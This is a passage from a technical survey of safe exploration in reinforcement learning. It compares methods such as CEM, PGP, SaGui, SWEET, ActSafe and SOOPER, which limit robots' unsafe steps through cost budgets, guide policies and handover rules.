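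Mutti and colleagues' experiments offer little evidence on the question. The researchers even added a wall to the car's valley so that reaching the top would no longer end the episode. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) treats mistakes as terminal states but doesn't rely only on ending the episode to deter them. Its agent first learns a separate safety policy from a reward for reaching desirable states. This reward alone proved insufficient because the network that estimates future reward tended to treat unsafe states as safe when they lay close to safe ones, so the method also measures the distance to the terminal states.

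### When wider exploration makes an agent safer

Exploration can also lead to safer behaviour. A robot that has found only one route to the store room, past the stairwell, can't choose a safer one until it explores further. When Kim and colleagues used videos of running to guide their four-legged robot, it ran upright and covered more ground than the robot trained with METRA, which rolled. A robot can therefore move safely and still achieve good coverage, though in this case its preference for certain movements came from the videos.

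Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues give the strongest evidence for this view in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024). They trained teams of agents on tasks such as exploring with several rovers and controlling the parts of a walking robot. Safety limits often make such teams too cautious to discover the joint behaviour that a task requires. Their method, E2C, adds a reward for novel observations, computed from visit counts or nearest-neighbour distances. It matched or exceeded the task performance of standard methods and reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50 per cent.

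However, the agents in this study also received a task reward, a cost signal for unsafe behaviour, and a limit on the total cost. Whenever a team exceeded the limit, the algorithm increased the penalty for further violations. The entropy reward helped the agents find ways to do the task within the limit, but the cost signal determined which behaviour counted as safe. The 50 per cent figure is the largest reduction, not the average.

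Aydeniz and colleagues distinguish maximising state entropy from adding policy entropy, which makes individual actions more random and can make a safety limit harder to respect. A rover, for example, may need to explore new ground while steering precisely along the edge of a crater. Their results support combining state entropy with a cost signal, but are no evidence that an agent without a cost signal would become safer by exploring more.

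## Maximising entropy under a safety constraint

In the ten-state example, the policy with the highest entropy spends 20 of every 100 steps in hazards. Given a cost signal and a cost budget, the agent instead looks for the most even state distribution among policies that stay within the budget. Entropies in this section are in nats.

### Adding a cost and a budget

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with a cost signal c and a cost budget B. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case with an infinite budget. Yang and Spaan leave out the task reward and define the exploration phase as

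maximise H(d) subject to E[total cost over T steps] ≤ B,

where d is the finite-horizon state distribution.

If the cost depends only on the state, the expected total cost is T Σ d(s) c(s), which is linear in the state distribution, so the problem remains convex. When there are few states and the transition probabilities are known, the solver described earlier needs only one more inequality. The difficulty again comes from unknown transitions and policies stored as neural networks.

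### What the budget does to coverage

In the ten-state example, the best policy divides its unsafe steps evenly between the two hazards and its safe steps evenly among the other eight states. The table shows the result for several budgets.

| Budget (unsafe steps per 100) | Steps in each hazard | Steps in each safe state | Maximum entropy | Entropy gained per extra unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
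| 20 or more | 10 | 10 | 2.303 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 11.25 | 2.266 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 11.875 | 2.209 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 12.375 | 2.122 | 0.032 |
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 2.079 | no upper limit |

Cutting the unsafe steps by 75 per cent, from 20 to 5, lowers the entropy by only 0.094, to 2.209. This is equivalent to going from an even spread over 10 states to one over 9.1, so coverage measured this way falls by less than a tenth.

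The last column also shows how to enforce a budget by penalising unsafe steps. Suppose the agent maximises its entropy minus w times the expected number of unsafe steps, where w is the *safety weight*. With w = 0.0156 it averages exactly five unsafe steps per episode, and this number falls as w rises. No finite weight brings it to zero, because the rate at which entropy increases with time spent in a hazard grows without limit as that time approaches zero. An operator who wants no unsafe steps must therefore block the actions that lead to them.

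Safety can reduce coverage much more when the agent cannot move freely. Suppose the eight safe states form two groups of four, and the only passage between the groups is a hazard. With a budget of zero, the agent must stay in the group where it starts, and the maximum entropy is ln 4, or 1.39. A budget of one unsafe step per episode lets it cross once, which raises the maximum entropy to about 2.11. Some budgets are impossible to meet. If the robot's wheels slip into a hazard on 2 per cent of steps whatever it does, no policy can average fewer than two unsafe steps per 100.

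### How CEM sets the safety weight

The operator rarely knows the right weight in advance, so Yang and Spaan's algorithm, Constrained Entropy Maximization (CEM), finds it during training. CEM extends MEPOL and repeats five steps. The numbers come from Yang's (2023) dissertation, *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which gives a fuller account of CEM.

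1. Run the current policy for 20 episodes and record the states, actions and costs.
2. Average the total cost per episode and subtract the budget.
3. Multiply the difference by a small learning rate and add it to the safety weight. If the weight is now negative, set it to zero.
4. Change the policy network to raise MEPOL's entropy estimate and lower the expected cost, multiplied by the safety weight. Stop when the state distribution has moved too far, or after 30 changes.
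5. Discard the batch and start again with the new policy.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a budget of 25, CEM raises the weight on cost by 0.2 when the average cost is 45 and lowers it by 0.05 when the average cost is 20. The weight rises only after the agent has exceeded the budget, so CEM does not keep the agent safe during training.

For step 4, CEM trains a second network to predict future cost. The *cost advantage* of an action is the future cost expected after it, minus the average over the policy's actions in that state. The update makes actions with a positive cost advantage less likely, and the safety weight determines how strongly. CEM also keeps each new policy closer to the old one than MEPOL does. CEM's trust region allows a divergence of 0.1 to 1 nats, compared with 15 in MEPOL's main experiments.

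CEM uses undiscounted cost to adjust the weight but discounted cost to update the policy. The weight has to enforce the real budget, which limits total cost regardless of when it is incurred. An electric vehicle's battery, for example, drains by the same amount whether the driving comes early or late. But using the undiscounted total to update the policy would make the updates noisy, because it attributes to each action all the cost that follows until the end of the episode. Discounting with γ = 0.99 limits this to the cost in roughly the next 100 steps.

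Yang and Spaan justify the combination in two steps. They prove that the policy update may use any strictly increasing function of the excess cost without changing the solution, except that the weight takes a different value. They then show that, for long episodes,

discounted excess ≈ undiscounted excess / (T(1 − γ)).

For T = 500 and γ = 0.99 the divisor is 5, so the weight ends up about five times as large.

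The approximation assumes that costs arise at a steady rate. If the agent spends the first 25 steps of a 500-step episode in a hazard, its discounted cost is 22.2. If it spends the last 25 steps there, the discounted cost is 0.19, although the undiscounted cost is the same. CEM's actual update largely avoids this problem because it discounts from the step when the agent acts, not from the start of the episode, so a late hazard still counts against the actions just before it.

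The printed CEM update has a sign error. Yang and Spaan define a loss to minimise, equal to the weighted cost minus the entropy, but their formula adds the gradient of this loss to the network's parameters, which would lower the entropy and raise the cost. Subtracting the gradient corrects the error. The dissertation repeats the error, but its agents learned to explore within their budgets, so the experiments presumably used the correct sign.

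### CEM in five environments

Yang and Spaan tested CEM in five simulated environments, with ten random seeds for each. Every unsafe step cost 1.

| Environment | State variables | What the agent must avoid | Steps per episode | Budget | Budget as share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | 2 | A hazard in the middle of a map | 1,200 | 10 | 0.8% |
| MountainCar | 2 | Driving too far left | 400 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
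| CartPole | 4 | Moving the cart out of a set region | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| PointGoal | 36 | Hazard zones and a vase | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| CarButton | 56 | Hazard zones, moving obstacles and wrong buttons | 500 | 25 | 5% |

The experiments compared CEM with MEPOL, which ignores costs, and with two versions of Soft Actor-Critic that adjust a safety weight as CEM does. One maximises only policy entropy, and the other also receives an intrinsic reward modelled on RE3's ln(1 + R).

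MEPOL explored widely in all five environments but exceeded the budgets. Both versions of Soft Actor-Critic learned safe policies, but they raised state entropy considerably only in MountainCar and CartPole. The version with the intrinsic reward generally did better, yet it still left much of the safe area unvisited in BasicNav and CartPole. Only CEM explored widely and had an average cost within the budget at the end of training.

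The evidence for wide coverage is strongest in the three smaller environments, where maps of the final policies show where the agents went (for CartPole, in two of the four variables). In PointGoal and CarButton, the evidence is a nearest-neighbour estimate of entropy, which CEM optimises directly but the Soft Actor-Critic agents do not. With 36 or 56 variables, this estimate can have a large systematic error. The cost results avoid this problem because they come from counting unsafe steps.

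Yang also varied four of CEM's settings in BasicNav. Changing the number of neighbours from 25 to 100 or the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99 made little difference. With a discount factor of 0.1, CEM predicts costs barely one step ahead, which is probably enough when the agent can turn away at the edge of a hazard. A vehicle that needs 50 steps to brake would need a higher discount factor.

Longer episodes improved exploration but made a fixed safety budget harder to meet, because ten unsafe steps are 2.5 per cent of a 400-step episode but only 0.6 per cent of a 1,600-step one. A loose trust region sometimes caused sudden losses of coverage, while a tight one slowed the reduction in unsafe steps without harming the final policy.

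### Over-exploring, over-cautious and balanced guides

Yang and Spaan tested whether safer exploration helps when an agent is later given a task. In PointGoal and CarButton, they trained a new policy, the student, on a task with an exploration policy as its guide. The student imitated the guide while its own behaviour was unsafe, and the guide could take over when the student began to act unsafely.

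| Guide | Source | Task reward | Safety during the task phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-exploring | MEPOL | Rose quickly | Little better than without a guide |
| Over-cautious | Soft Actor-Critic, policy entropy only | Worse than without a guide | Safe |
| Balanced | CEM | Rose quickly | Safe |

A low cost alone is a poor criterion for choosing an exploration policy. An over-cautious guide that hardly moves the robot is safe, but it gives the student little information about the environment.

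The comparison between MEPOL and CEM is less clear because Yang and Spaan switched off the takeover mechanism for the MEPOL guide. This was sensible, since an unsafe policy is no use for rescuing the student, but it means the CEM student's better safety reflects both the guide and the extra mechanism. The learning curves also leave out the exploration phase, in which CEM used 5 million steps (500 rounds of 20 episodes, with 500 steps each) before the task began.

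### A penalty in place of a learned weight

CEM's safety weight always lags behind the policy. If it reacts too strongly or too slowly, the policy can swing from one side of the budget to the other. The Policy Gradient Penalty method (PGP), which Wolf and colleagues published in 2026, has no separately learned weight. It minimises

−H + β × (excess cost)²,

where the excess is zero for a policy within the limit and β is a constant. H is the entropy of the discounted distribution over state-action pairs, so PGP also values varied actions. Beyond the limit, the penalty acts like a safety weight of 2β times the excess. It therefore responds as soon as the measured cost changes.

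Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Estimate each state-action pair's share of the visits, and from these shares the excess cost.
3. Give each pair a reward of −ln d(s, a), minus 2β × excess × c(s, a).
4. Use the same batch to change the policy slightly in the direction that raises this reward.

The algorithm returns the last policy. Using the same batch for both the rewards and the policy update reduces the experience needed but introduces a bias, because errors in the two are related. Wolf and colleagues prove a bound on this bias.

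A quadratic penalty usually leaves the final policy slightly over the limit, because a very small excess adds entropy and incurs almost no penalty. Suppose the limit in the ten-state example is 5 unsafe steps per 100, and the excess is measured as a fraction of all steps. The best policy for the penalised objective then takes 9.4 unsafe steps per 100 with β = 10, 5.7 with β = 100, and 5.08 with β = 1,000. An operator who can't accept the overshoot can train with a limit somewhat below the real one.

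In Wolf and colleagues' grid world, a large β mainly slowed training. Convergence took about 2,200 rounds with β = 0.005 and 10,000 with β = 100, while the final entropy hardly changed. The right range for β depends on the scale of the costs. They needed a larger β when they reduced the cost of a hole from 50 to 2.

PGP also accepts limits without a cost signal. In one test, the policy had to keep its state-action distribution close to that of a reference policy, which always moved a point towards the centre of a square. As Wolf and colleagues relaxed the limit, coverage became more even. An operator with a trusted policy but no list of hazards could use this kind of limit, although staying close to a safe policy on average does not guarantee that every departure from it is safe.

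### What the guarantee covers

Wolf and colleagues prove that, for a tolerance ε, the single policy PGP returns has entropy within ε of the best possible and a cost that exceeds the limit by at most ε, both in expectation over the randomness of training. This takes on the order of 1/ε² updates with 1/ε⁴ episodes each, or 1/ε⁶ episodes in total, so halving ε multiplies the number of episodes by 64.

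The bound also grows roughly as the cube of the number of state-action pairs. For ten states with ten actions each and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10¹² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Wolf and colleagues expect far fewer to be enough, and batches of eight episodes worked in their grid world.

The guarantee has three main conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
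- A small change in the state-action distribution never requires a large change in the policy's parameters. Wolf and colleagues verify this for a policy stored as a table, provided every state has some chance of being the starting state. Their verification does not cover a robot that always starts in the charging room.
- Some finite safety weight gives the same optimum as the limit itself. Wolf and colleagues write that, for a linear cost limit, a single policy within the limit is enough to ensure this. The ten-state example with a budget of zero is an exception, since no finite weight keeps the agent out of the hazards completely.

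The condition on starting states excludes environments with few starting states. Yang and Spaan focus on these environments because an agent that can start anywhere may cover the environment without moving.

### The comparison with a primal-dual method

Methods that alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the weight, as CEM does, are called *primal-dual*. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) analyses one that applies to entropy and other concave objectives. The analysis assumes that some policy stays below the limit by a definite margin, which keeps the required weight finite. After T rounds, the average shortfall from the optimum and the average violation are both at most on the order of T^(−1/3). A variant that trains against a slightly tighter limit reduces the average violation to zero.

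These averages cover all the policies from training. If successive policies alternate between 0 and 10 unsafe steps per episode, they meet a budget of 5 on average, but half of them exceed it. An operator could store all the policies and pick one at random for each episode, as in Hazan and colleagues' mixtures, but an operator who keeps only the last policy has no guarantee that it meets the budget.

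Wolf and colleagues compared PGP with a later version of this method in two environments, a grid world and SafeCartpole. The grid world has four holes in the middle. Each step in a hole adds 50 to the total cost and every other step subtracts 0.001. The total must not exceed zero, so the agent can be in a hole for at most about one step in 50,000. In SafeCartpole, a pole hangs from a cart, and the agent has to swing it up to reach many of the possible states. The cost is how far the cart goes beyond 2 units from the centre.

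The table shows how many policies from late in training stayed within the limit, allowing for the tolerance. It covers the last 1,000 rounds of ten training runs on the grid and the last 500 rounds of five runs on SafeCartpole.

| Environment | Tolerance | PGP | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.1 | 97.21% | 65.33% |
| Grid world | 0.01 | 92.43% | 51.01% |
| SafeCartpole | 0.1 | 96.89% | 70.03% |
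| SafeCartpole | 0.01 | 94.49% | 53.33% |

PGP did not achieve this by keeping still. On SafeCartpole, 86 per cent of its late policies held the pole up for more than 60 steps, compared with 42 per cent for the primal-dual method.

The comparison looks fair, because Wolf and colleagues tried a wide range of settings for the primal-dual method on the grid and used the best. However, it uses only ten and five training runs, and successive policies within a run resemble each other. At the stricter tolerance, about one in 13 of PGP's late policies still exceeds the limit on the grid, and about one in 18 does on SafeCartpole. An operator should therefore measure the cost of the exact policy that will be deployed.

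The SafeCartpole result is only experimental, because the theorem does not cover continuous states. In that experiment, PGP estimated the state distribution by fitting a mixture of 16 normal distributions, and training took about 49 million steps. Wolf and colleagues did not test CEM, so their results do not show whether PGP or CEM works better on a robot.

### Is CEM only a heuristic?

Wolf and colleagues describe CEM and related methods as heuristic, with no guarantee of global convergence even in small environments. Yang and Spaan do claim approximate convergence, based on a theorem from *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021), a study of limits on how often an agent may visit each state.

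The theorem applies if each policy update ends within ε of the best possible result for the current safety weight, and if the function that the update minimises is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least some fixed μ. The safety weight then converges to within a constant times √(ε/μ) of an optimal weight.

The curvature condition is the smaller problem. The CEM paper says that it may fail and suggests adding a term to enforce it, while the dissertation states that it holds. The condition holds with finitely many states, because the second derivative of −H with respect to d(s) is 1/d(s), which is at least 1.

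The condition on the policy updates is much harder to meet. CEM makes at most 30 small changes to a neural network in each round, and entropy is not a concave function of the action probabilities. Yang and Spaan give no bound on ε, and the theorem allows a large error if ε is large. The stated result also describes the weight and the corresponding optimal value, not the cost of the final policy.

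Wolf and colleagues are therefore right that CEM has no global guarantee, though they do not discuss its conditional guarantee. PGP has a stronger theorem, but it applies only to finite environments. For a robot with continuous states, the evidence for either method is experimental.

### Rare disasters within the budget

All these methods limit expected cost, which permits very different patterns of harm. Suppose the limit is an average of 5 unsafe steps per episode. One policy takes 5 unsafe steps in every episode. Another takes 100 in one episode out of 20 and none in the rest. Both average 5, so both count as safe. As *SteinGate* (2026) points out, a limit on the average lets many safe runs offset a rare catastrophe.

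A common alternative is to limit the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst 10 per cent, it is 5 for the steady policy and 50 for the erratic one. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, call a policy tail-safe only if this figure is within the budget. They train five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks and look for policies whose average cost is within the budget but whose conditional value at risk is not. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) builds the same kind of limit into training.

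Another option is to limit the probability that an episode exceeds the budget. That probability is zero for the steady policy and 5 per cent for the erratic one. It does not depend on how far an episode exceeds the budget, so 6 unsafe steps count the same as 100.

Rare disasters are also hard to measure. CEM estimates cost from a batch of 20 episodes per round. With the erratic policy, 36 per cent of batches contain no disaster. After such a batch, CEM measures a cost of zero and lowers the safety weight, although the policy is no safer. If the disaster occurs once in 100 episodes, 82 per cent of batches contain none.

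This problem is more severe for limits on the worst episodes, since the worst 10 per cent of 20 episodes is only two. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that two standard ways of estimating such limits fail when violations are rare, and proposes a more stable one.

Yang's dissertation warns that limiting expected cost can be hazardous. It develops methods that limit conditional value at risk for agents with a known task, but CEM still limits expected cost. PGP cannot simply limit conditional value at risk instead, because its limits must depend on the state-action distribution, which averages over episodes and so does not show how cost varies between them.

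### When unsafe steps are a poor measure of harm

If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, brushing against a vase counts as much as falling down the stairs. In the ten-state example with a budget of 5, the agent spends 2.5 steps per episode in each hazard, even if one is far more dangerous. If the operator raises the cost of the more dangerous hazard to 10 per step, the best policy enters it about once in 500 episodes and uses nearly the whole budget on the milder one. Visits drop this sharply because a state's share of visits falls exponentially with its cost.

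An operator who can't put numbers on the relative harm can set separate limits instead. Qin and colleagues limit each state's share of visits individually. In one of their tests, this kept electric vehicles from crowding the charging stations in a simulated Manhattan, while the standard methods exceeded the limits. These limits still apply to averages, so they do not prevent rare disasters.

Ending an episode after an accident can make the accident's total cost too low, because no further costs accumulate. The navigation study charges a cost when the robot comes within a set distance of an obstacle, and ends the episode if it collides. If each step in the danger zone costs 1, a robot that drives straight into a wall may collect a cost of 3, while one that passes safely alongside it collects 20. The collision itself therefore needs a large cost, so that crashing doesn't count as the safer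 behaviour.

With a poorly chosen cost, a limit on the worst episodes can even favour the more destructive policy. One of the two policies for the hazard with no exit enters it after 90 steps of every episode, and the other enters it immediately in one episode out of ten. If the cost is the number of unsafe steps, the worst 10 per cent of episodes have an average cost of 10 under the first policy and 100 under the second. A limit of 10 would therefore allow the first policy, which destroys the robot in every episode, and rule out the second, which destroys it in a tenth of them. Counting only entry into the hazard avoids this, because an ordinary budget of 0.1 then allows only the second policy.

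## Staying safe during the exploration phase itself

CEM and PGP are designed to produce a policy that stays within its cost budget at the end of training. Before then, the agent may exceed the budget in thousands of episodes. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot can fall down the stairwell in its first episode.

### Three safety promises

Papers on safe exploration make three different promises. Each depends on something the operator must have before the agent starts.

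| Promise | Episodes it covers | What the operator needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Safe final policy | Those run with the finished policy | A cost signal, and a place where accidents are acceptable |
| Safe task phase | All episodes after the reward arrives | The same, plus good reason to think that hazards behave alike in both places |
| Safe exploration | All episodes from the first | A cost signal, plus a safe policy to start from or reliable knowledge of the environment |

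The methods in most of these papers still limit only the expected cost, so a single episode can exceed the budget. No algorithm can make exploration safe for an agent that starts with no information, because its first action might be dangerous.

### SaGui: a guide for the task phase

Yang and colleagues designed SaGui ("safe guide") to make the task phase safe. They first train a policy, the guide, in a controlled environment that has a cost signal but no task reward. The guide then helps a new policy, the student, learn a task in the real environment. Yang and Spaan used a similar setup to compare CEM with other exploration policies.

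SaGui rewards its guide for the distance it moves at each step and for policy entropy, rather than for state entropy. A learned safety weight keeps the guide's safety cost within the limit. A robot that circles at full speed can receive as much reward as one that crosses the building, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not explicitly promote exploration. But in their tests it led to wider coverage than policy entropy alone. They suggest replacing it with state entropy in future work.

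In the task phase, the student controls the robot at the start of each episode. After the first unsafe step, the guide takes over until the episode ends. The student learns from both sets of steps, and its reward is

task reward + β ln π_guide(a|s),

where β is the student's safety weight and π_guide(a|s) is the probability that the guide would choose the same action. An action that the guide would choose half the time lowers the reward by 0.7β, and one it would choose 1 per cent of the time lowers it by 4.6β. As in CEM, the weight falls once the policy is within its budget, so the student imitates the guide less as it becomes safer.

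The guide may observe less than the student. In the experiments, for example, it cannot see the goal, which did not exist when it trained. Yang and colleagues prove that a policy that is safe in the controlled environment is also safe in the real one under three conditions:

- Both environments have the same actions.
- The real budget is at least as large as the training budget.
- If two real states look the same to the guide, each action has the same expected future cost in both.

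Yang and colleagues state the last condition for every policy, but it does not hold for every policy even in their own experiments. The future cost of a policy that drives to the goal depends on which hazards lie on the way. However, the proof requires the condition only for policies that, like the guide, ignore the goal.

In practice, the requirement that the two environments share their safety dynamics is harder to meet. If the laboratory floor is dry and the real one is wet, the robot takes longer to stop and may slide into a hazard that the guide had learned to avoid. The theorem also covers only the guide acting alone, so the evidence for the student and guide together is experimental.

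Yang and colleagues tested SaGui on three simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs each and limits of 5, 8 and 25 unsafe steps in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. SaGui's average number of unsafe steps stayed within the limit throughout the task phase. Two standard algorithms exceeded the limit early on when they started from scratch, and on the hardest task they never became safe. Starting them from policies that had already explored with the same signal for unsafe steps did not make them safer. An operator therefore cannot assume that a safe exploration policy will stay safe during fine-tuning.

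The guide and the student both needed to collect data. The student exceeded the budget early in training when it collected all the data itself. When the guide collected all of it, the robot stayed safe, but the student did not learn a good, safe policy.

The guide takes over only after an unsafe step, which is too late if that step is a fall down the stairs. The results also exclude the guide's training and any accidents during it.

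### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel try to keep the agent safe while it explores by making sure it can return home. They accept an exploration policy only if, after a recall at a random moment, some return policy would bring the agent home with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.98. Because the agent does not know the map, they average this probability over all the maps it considers possible.

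A single return policy has to work for all those maps. Suppose the robot knows that one of two corridors leads back and the other ends in a drop, but not which is which. A way back certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50 per cent chance of choosing it.

Planning with an average of the possible maps also gives the wrong answer. If a door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, it opens on half of all attempts in the average map, so a robot that keeps pushing seems certain to get through. On the Martian terrain, a rover that planned with the average map did as badly as one with no safety requirement, even though it was required to have a 0.98 probability of return.

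Finding out whether an acceptable policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a cautious lower bound on the probability of return. In one of their grid worlds, the way back is open with probability 0.8, but the bound doubles the 0.2 risk of failure and gives 0.6. The algorithm computes the best return policy and then the best exploring policy that meets the requirement. It plans again after every step, which took about 6 seconds on the Martian map at the 0.98 level, compared with 1.6 seconds for unrestricted exploration. As printed, the algorithm treats the agent's current position as its new home each time it plans, so small risks can add up over a long run.

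The method needs realistic probabilities for the unknown parts of the map. The agent must also be able to learn about a place before entering it, which a robot cannot do if it has no way to detect stairs before falling down them. The simulated rover had height data from a satellite and could measure the ground ahead.

### Starting from a safe policy

An operator may already have a cautious policy that works, such as a set of hand-written driving rules. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, start from such a baseline policy, whose expected cost must be below the budget by a known margin. Their framework, SWEET, repeats four steps:

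1. Run the current policy and update the estimated transition probabilities.
2. Predict the cost of other policies, and add to each prediction a bound on its error.
3. If the baseline's own total is still too close to the budget, run the baseline again.
4. Otherwise, consider all policies whose total is within the budget, and run the one with the largest error bound.

Exploration ends when the largest error bound is small enough. With high probability, every policy the agent ran until then had an expected cost within the budget. The estimated transitions are now accurate enough to plan a near-optimal policy for any reward, even under a different cost budget.

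SWEET can learn about dangerous places because the budget allows the agent to visit them occasionally. Suppose the baseline never takes an unsafe step, and a risky policy takes 50 per episode. With a budget of 5, the agent can follow the risky policy in up to one episode out of ten. Huang and colleagues describe their result as zero constraint violation, which still allows accidents. Their theorem also requires a budget above zero.

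The title's claim about sample complexity holds for some quantities but not for others. For S states, A actions, a horizon of H and an error of ε, the sufficient number of episodes for safe exploration is about

(HS²A/Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here κ is the baseline's margin, and Δ is the difference between the budget and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. Without a safety limit, the number is about HS²A/ε². The number of episodes therefore grows at the same rate with the number of states and actions, and with the required accuracy.

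However, the factor 1/Δ² can be large because the formula scales costs so that an episode's total is at most 1. A budget of 5 unsafe steps in 100 becomes 0.05, so Δ is at most 0.05 and the factor is at least 400. If the task phase has a new, equally tight budget, the bound rises by another factor of at least 400. A real run may need far fewer episodes than these bounds, but the theorem supports the phrase "nearly no additional" only when the budget is loose.

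### Widening the safe set

SWEET's guarantees require an environment with few enough states to list or with a low-rank structure. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) works with continuous states and actions. The algorithm starts with a set of safe policies and learns a model that predicts the next state and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. In the exploration phase, it runs the safe policy whose path passes through the most uncertain predictions. Once it is given a reward, it looks for the best policy for that reward within the safe set, which exploration has enlarged.

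To enlarge the set, ActSafe computes a known policy's worst-case cost, which is its highest expected cost under any model that fits the data. It then adds a similar policy to the set if this worst-case cost, plus an allowance for the difference between the two policies, is within the budget. If the budget is 5 and the worst-case cost is 4, a policy with an allowance of 0.5 qualifies, but one with an allowance of 2 does not. If more data lower the worst-case cost to 2.5, the second policy qualifies too.

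As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the budget. The proof assumes that the cost function is known and that the environment responds smoothly to the agent's actions, with known limits on how abruptly that response can change. The edge of a stairwell fits the smoothness assumption poorly, because a few centimetres separate a safe step from a fall. The number of exploration episodes shown to be sufficient grows at least with the sixth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by at least 64.

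On a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe used a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its own predictions. It explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost, while a version that planned with the average prediction exceeded the limits. However, ActSafe later earned less reward than that version.

For camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. They first collected data for 200,000 steps without a safety requirement, because a network with random weights cannot predict danger. After this warm-up, ActSafe had much lower safety costs than the methods it was compared with, although it exceeded the limit once in a separate test with sparse rewards. An operator who wants every episode to be safe must therefore collect the warm-up data somewhere else.

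### Handing over before the budget runs out

SaGui's guide waits for an unsafe step before it takes control. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, hand over earlier. Their algorithm, SOOPER, has a cautious policy from a simulator or from old data, called the prior policy. Before each step it adds two numbers:

- the cost so far in the episode
- a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy.

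The agent takes its proposed action if the cost so far plus the action's estimated future cost is below the budget. Otherwise, the prior policy selects the action. With a budget of 5 and a cost so far of 2, an action with an estimated future cost of 2.5 is acceptable, but one with an estimate of 3.5 is not. (The actual formula discounts later costs.) The estimate becomes less pessimistic as the model improves, so the prior policy intervenes less often.

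Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof requires smoothness assumptions like ActSafe's and a prior policy that is safe under every model the operator considers plausible at the start. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, its average cost stayed within the budget throughout training, and its final reward was about twice that of the prior policy.

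SOOPER has no separate exploration phase. It maximises the task reward plus a bonus for model uncertainty, because Wendl and colleagues consider it wasteful to train an extra policy unrelated to the task. That criticism is fair when there is one task, but less so when many tasks will share the results of the exploration.

### Which methods maximise state entropy

None of the methods in this section that protect the task phase or the exploration phase maximises state entropy.

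| Method | What the agent explores for | Safety promise |
|---|---|---|
| CEM and PGP | State entropy (PGP includes actions) | Safe final policy |
| SaGui | Movement and policy entropy | Safe task phase |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | Unseen terrain | A chosen probability of return during exploration |
| SWEET | Model uncertainty | Safe exploration |
| ActSafe | Model uncertainty | Safe exploration, after any warm-up |
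| SOOPER | Task reward and model uncertainty | Safe learning of one task |

Reducing model uncertainty is a suitable goal for safe exploration because the agent also learns which further policies are safe. Increasing state entropy does not inherently teach it this. For example, a robot can spread its visits evenly over the rooms it already knows without learning whether the next one is dangerous.

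The two aims may still be compatible, because SOOPER's handover rule does not depend on what the exploring policy maximises. An operator could apply the rule to a policy that maximises state entropy, though Wendl and colleagues did not test this combination. The entropy estimate would have to include the steps chosen by the prior policy, since they also determine where the robot spends its time.

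### Where the cost signal comes from

Every guarantee in this section depends on the cost signal. If the signal is zero at the top of the stairs, a robot can fall in every episode and the guarantee will still hold. Three skill-discovery projects supply safety information in different ways.

**Hand-written rules.** *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) presents URSA, a method that learns a varied set of gaits on a real four-legged robot. URSA maximises the entropy of a collection of skills, not of states. The operator writes a cost function that is positive whenever the robot is not upright, and URSA keeps only features of safe states in its collection. After five hours of real-world training, the robot chose among its gaits to cope with disabled joints and legs. It did better than the comparison method in three of five tests, with two runs each.

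That result shows adaptability rather than safety. The posture rule does not cover location, and a person had to return the robot to its test area when it left. A robot that walks upright towards a stairwell satisfies the rule until it falls. The limit also applies to a discounted sum of costs, so negative costs for upright steps can offset falls. If an upright step cost −0.1 and a fallen one cost 1, the robot could spend about one step in eleven on the ground and still meet the limit. Grillotti and colleagues suggest that future work learn the safety boundaries from data.

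**Human preferences.** *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) introduces HaSD, which fits a reward function to a person's judgements of which of two short clips shows better behaviour, then adds it to the reward for discovering skills. In a navigation test, an agent later used these skills to reach new goals without further information about the hazards. It had an average cost of 6.7 and reached 98.5 per cent of the goals, compared with 12.01 and 99.5 per cent for skills learned without preferences.

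A computer simulated the preferences in that test from a known reward function. With only 40 answers, the skills were no better aligned than those learned without any. Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a reward function on 1,400 of their own judgements, which took an hour to collect, and obtained similar results with more noise. This method misses a hazard if none of the clips show it or the person does not notice it. Training also begins with a period that uses no preferences, so the agent may meet the hazard before anyone can object.

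Kim and colleagues' method, DoDont, trains a classifier on eight instruction videos, four of desirable behaviour and four of undesirable behaviour. The classifier estimates how likely the movement at each step is to come from a desirable video, and DoDont multiplies the skill reward by that estimate. Kim and colleagues compared the videos with a hand-written reward for running. Both worked on a simple two-legged robot, but only the videos led to effective running on a four-legged robot.

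If the videos show running on open ground, the classifier may give a high score to running towards a stairwell, because the movement looks the same. Also, a low score removes the reward for a step but adds no penalty, so the agent avoids the step only if it could earn more elsewhere.

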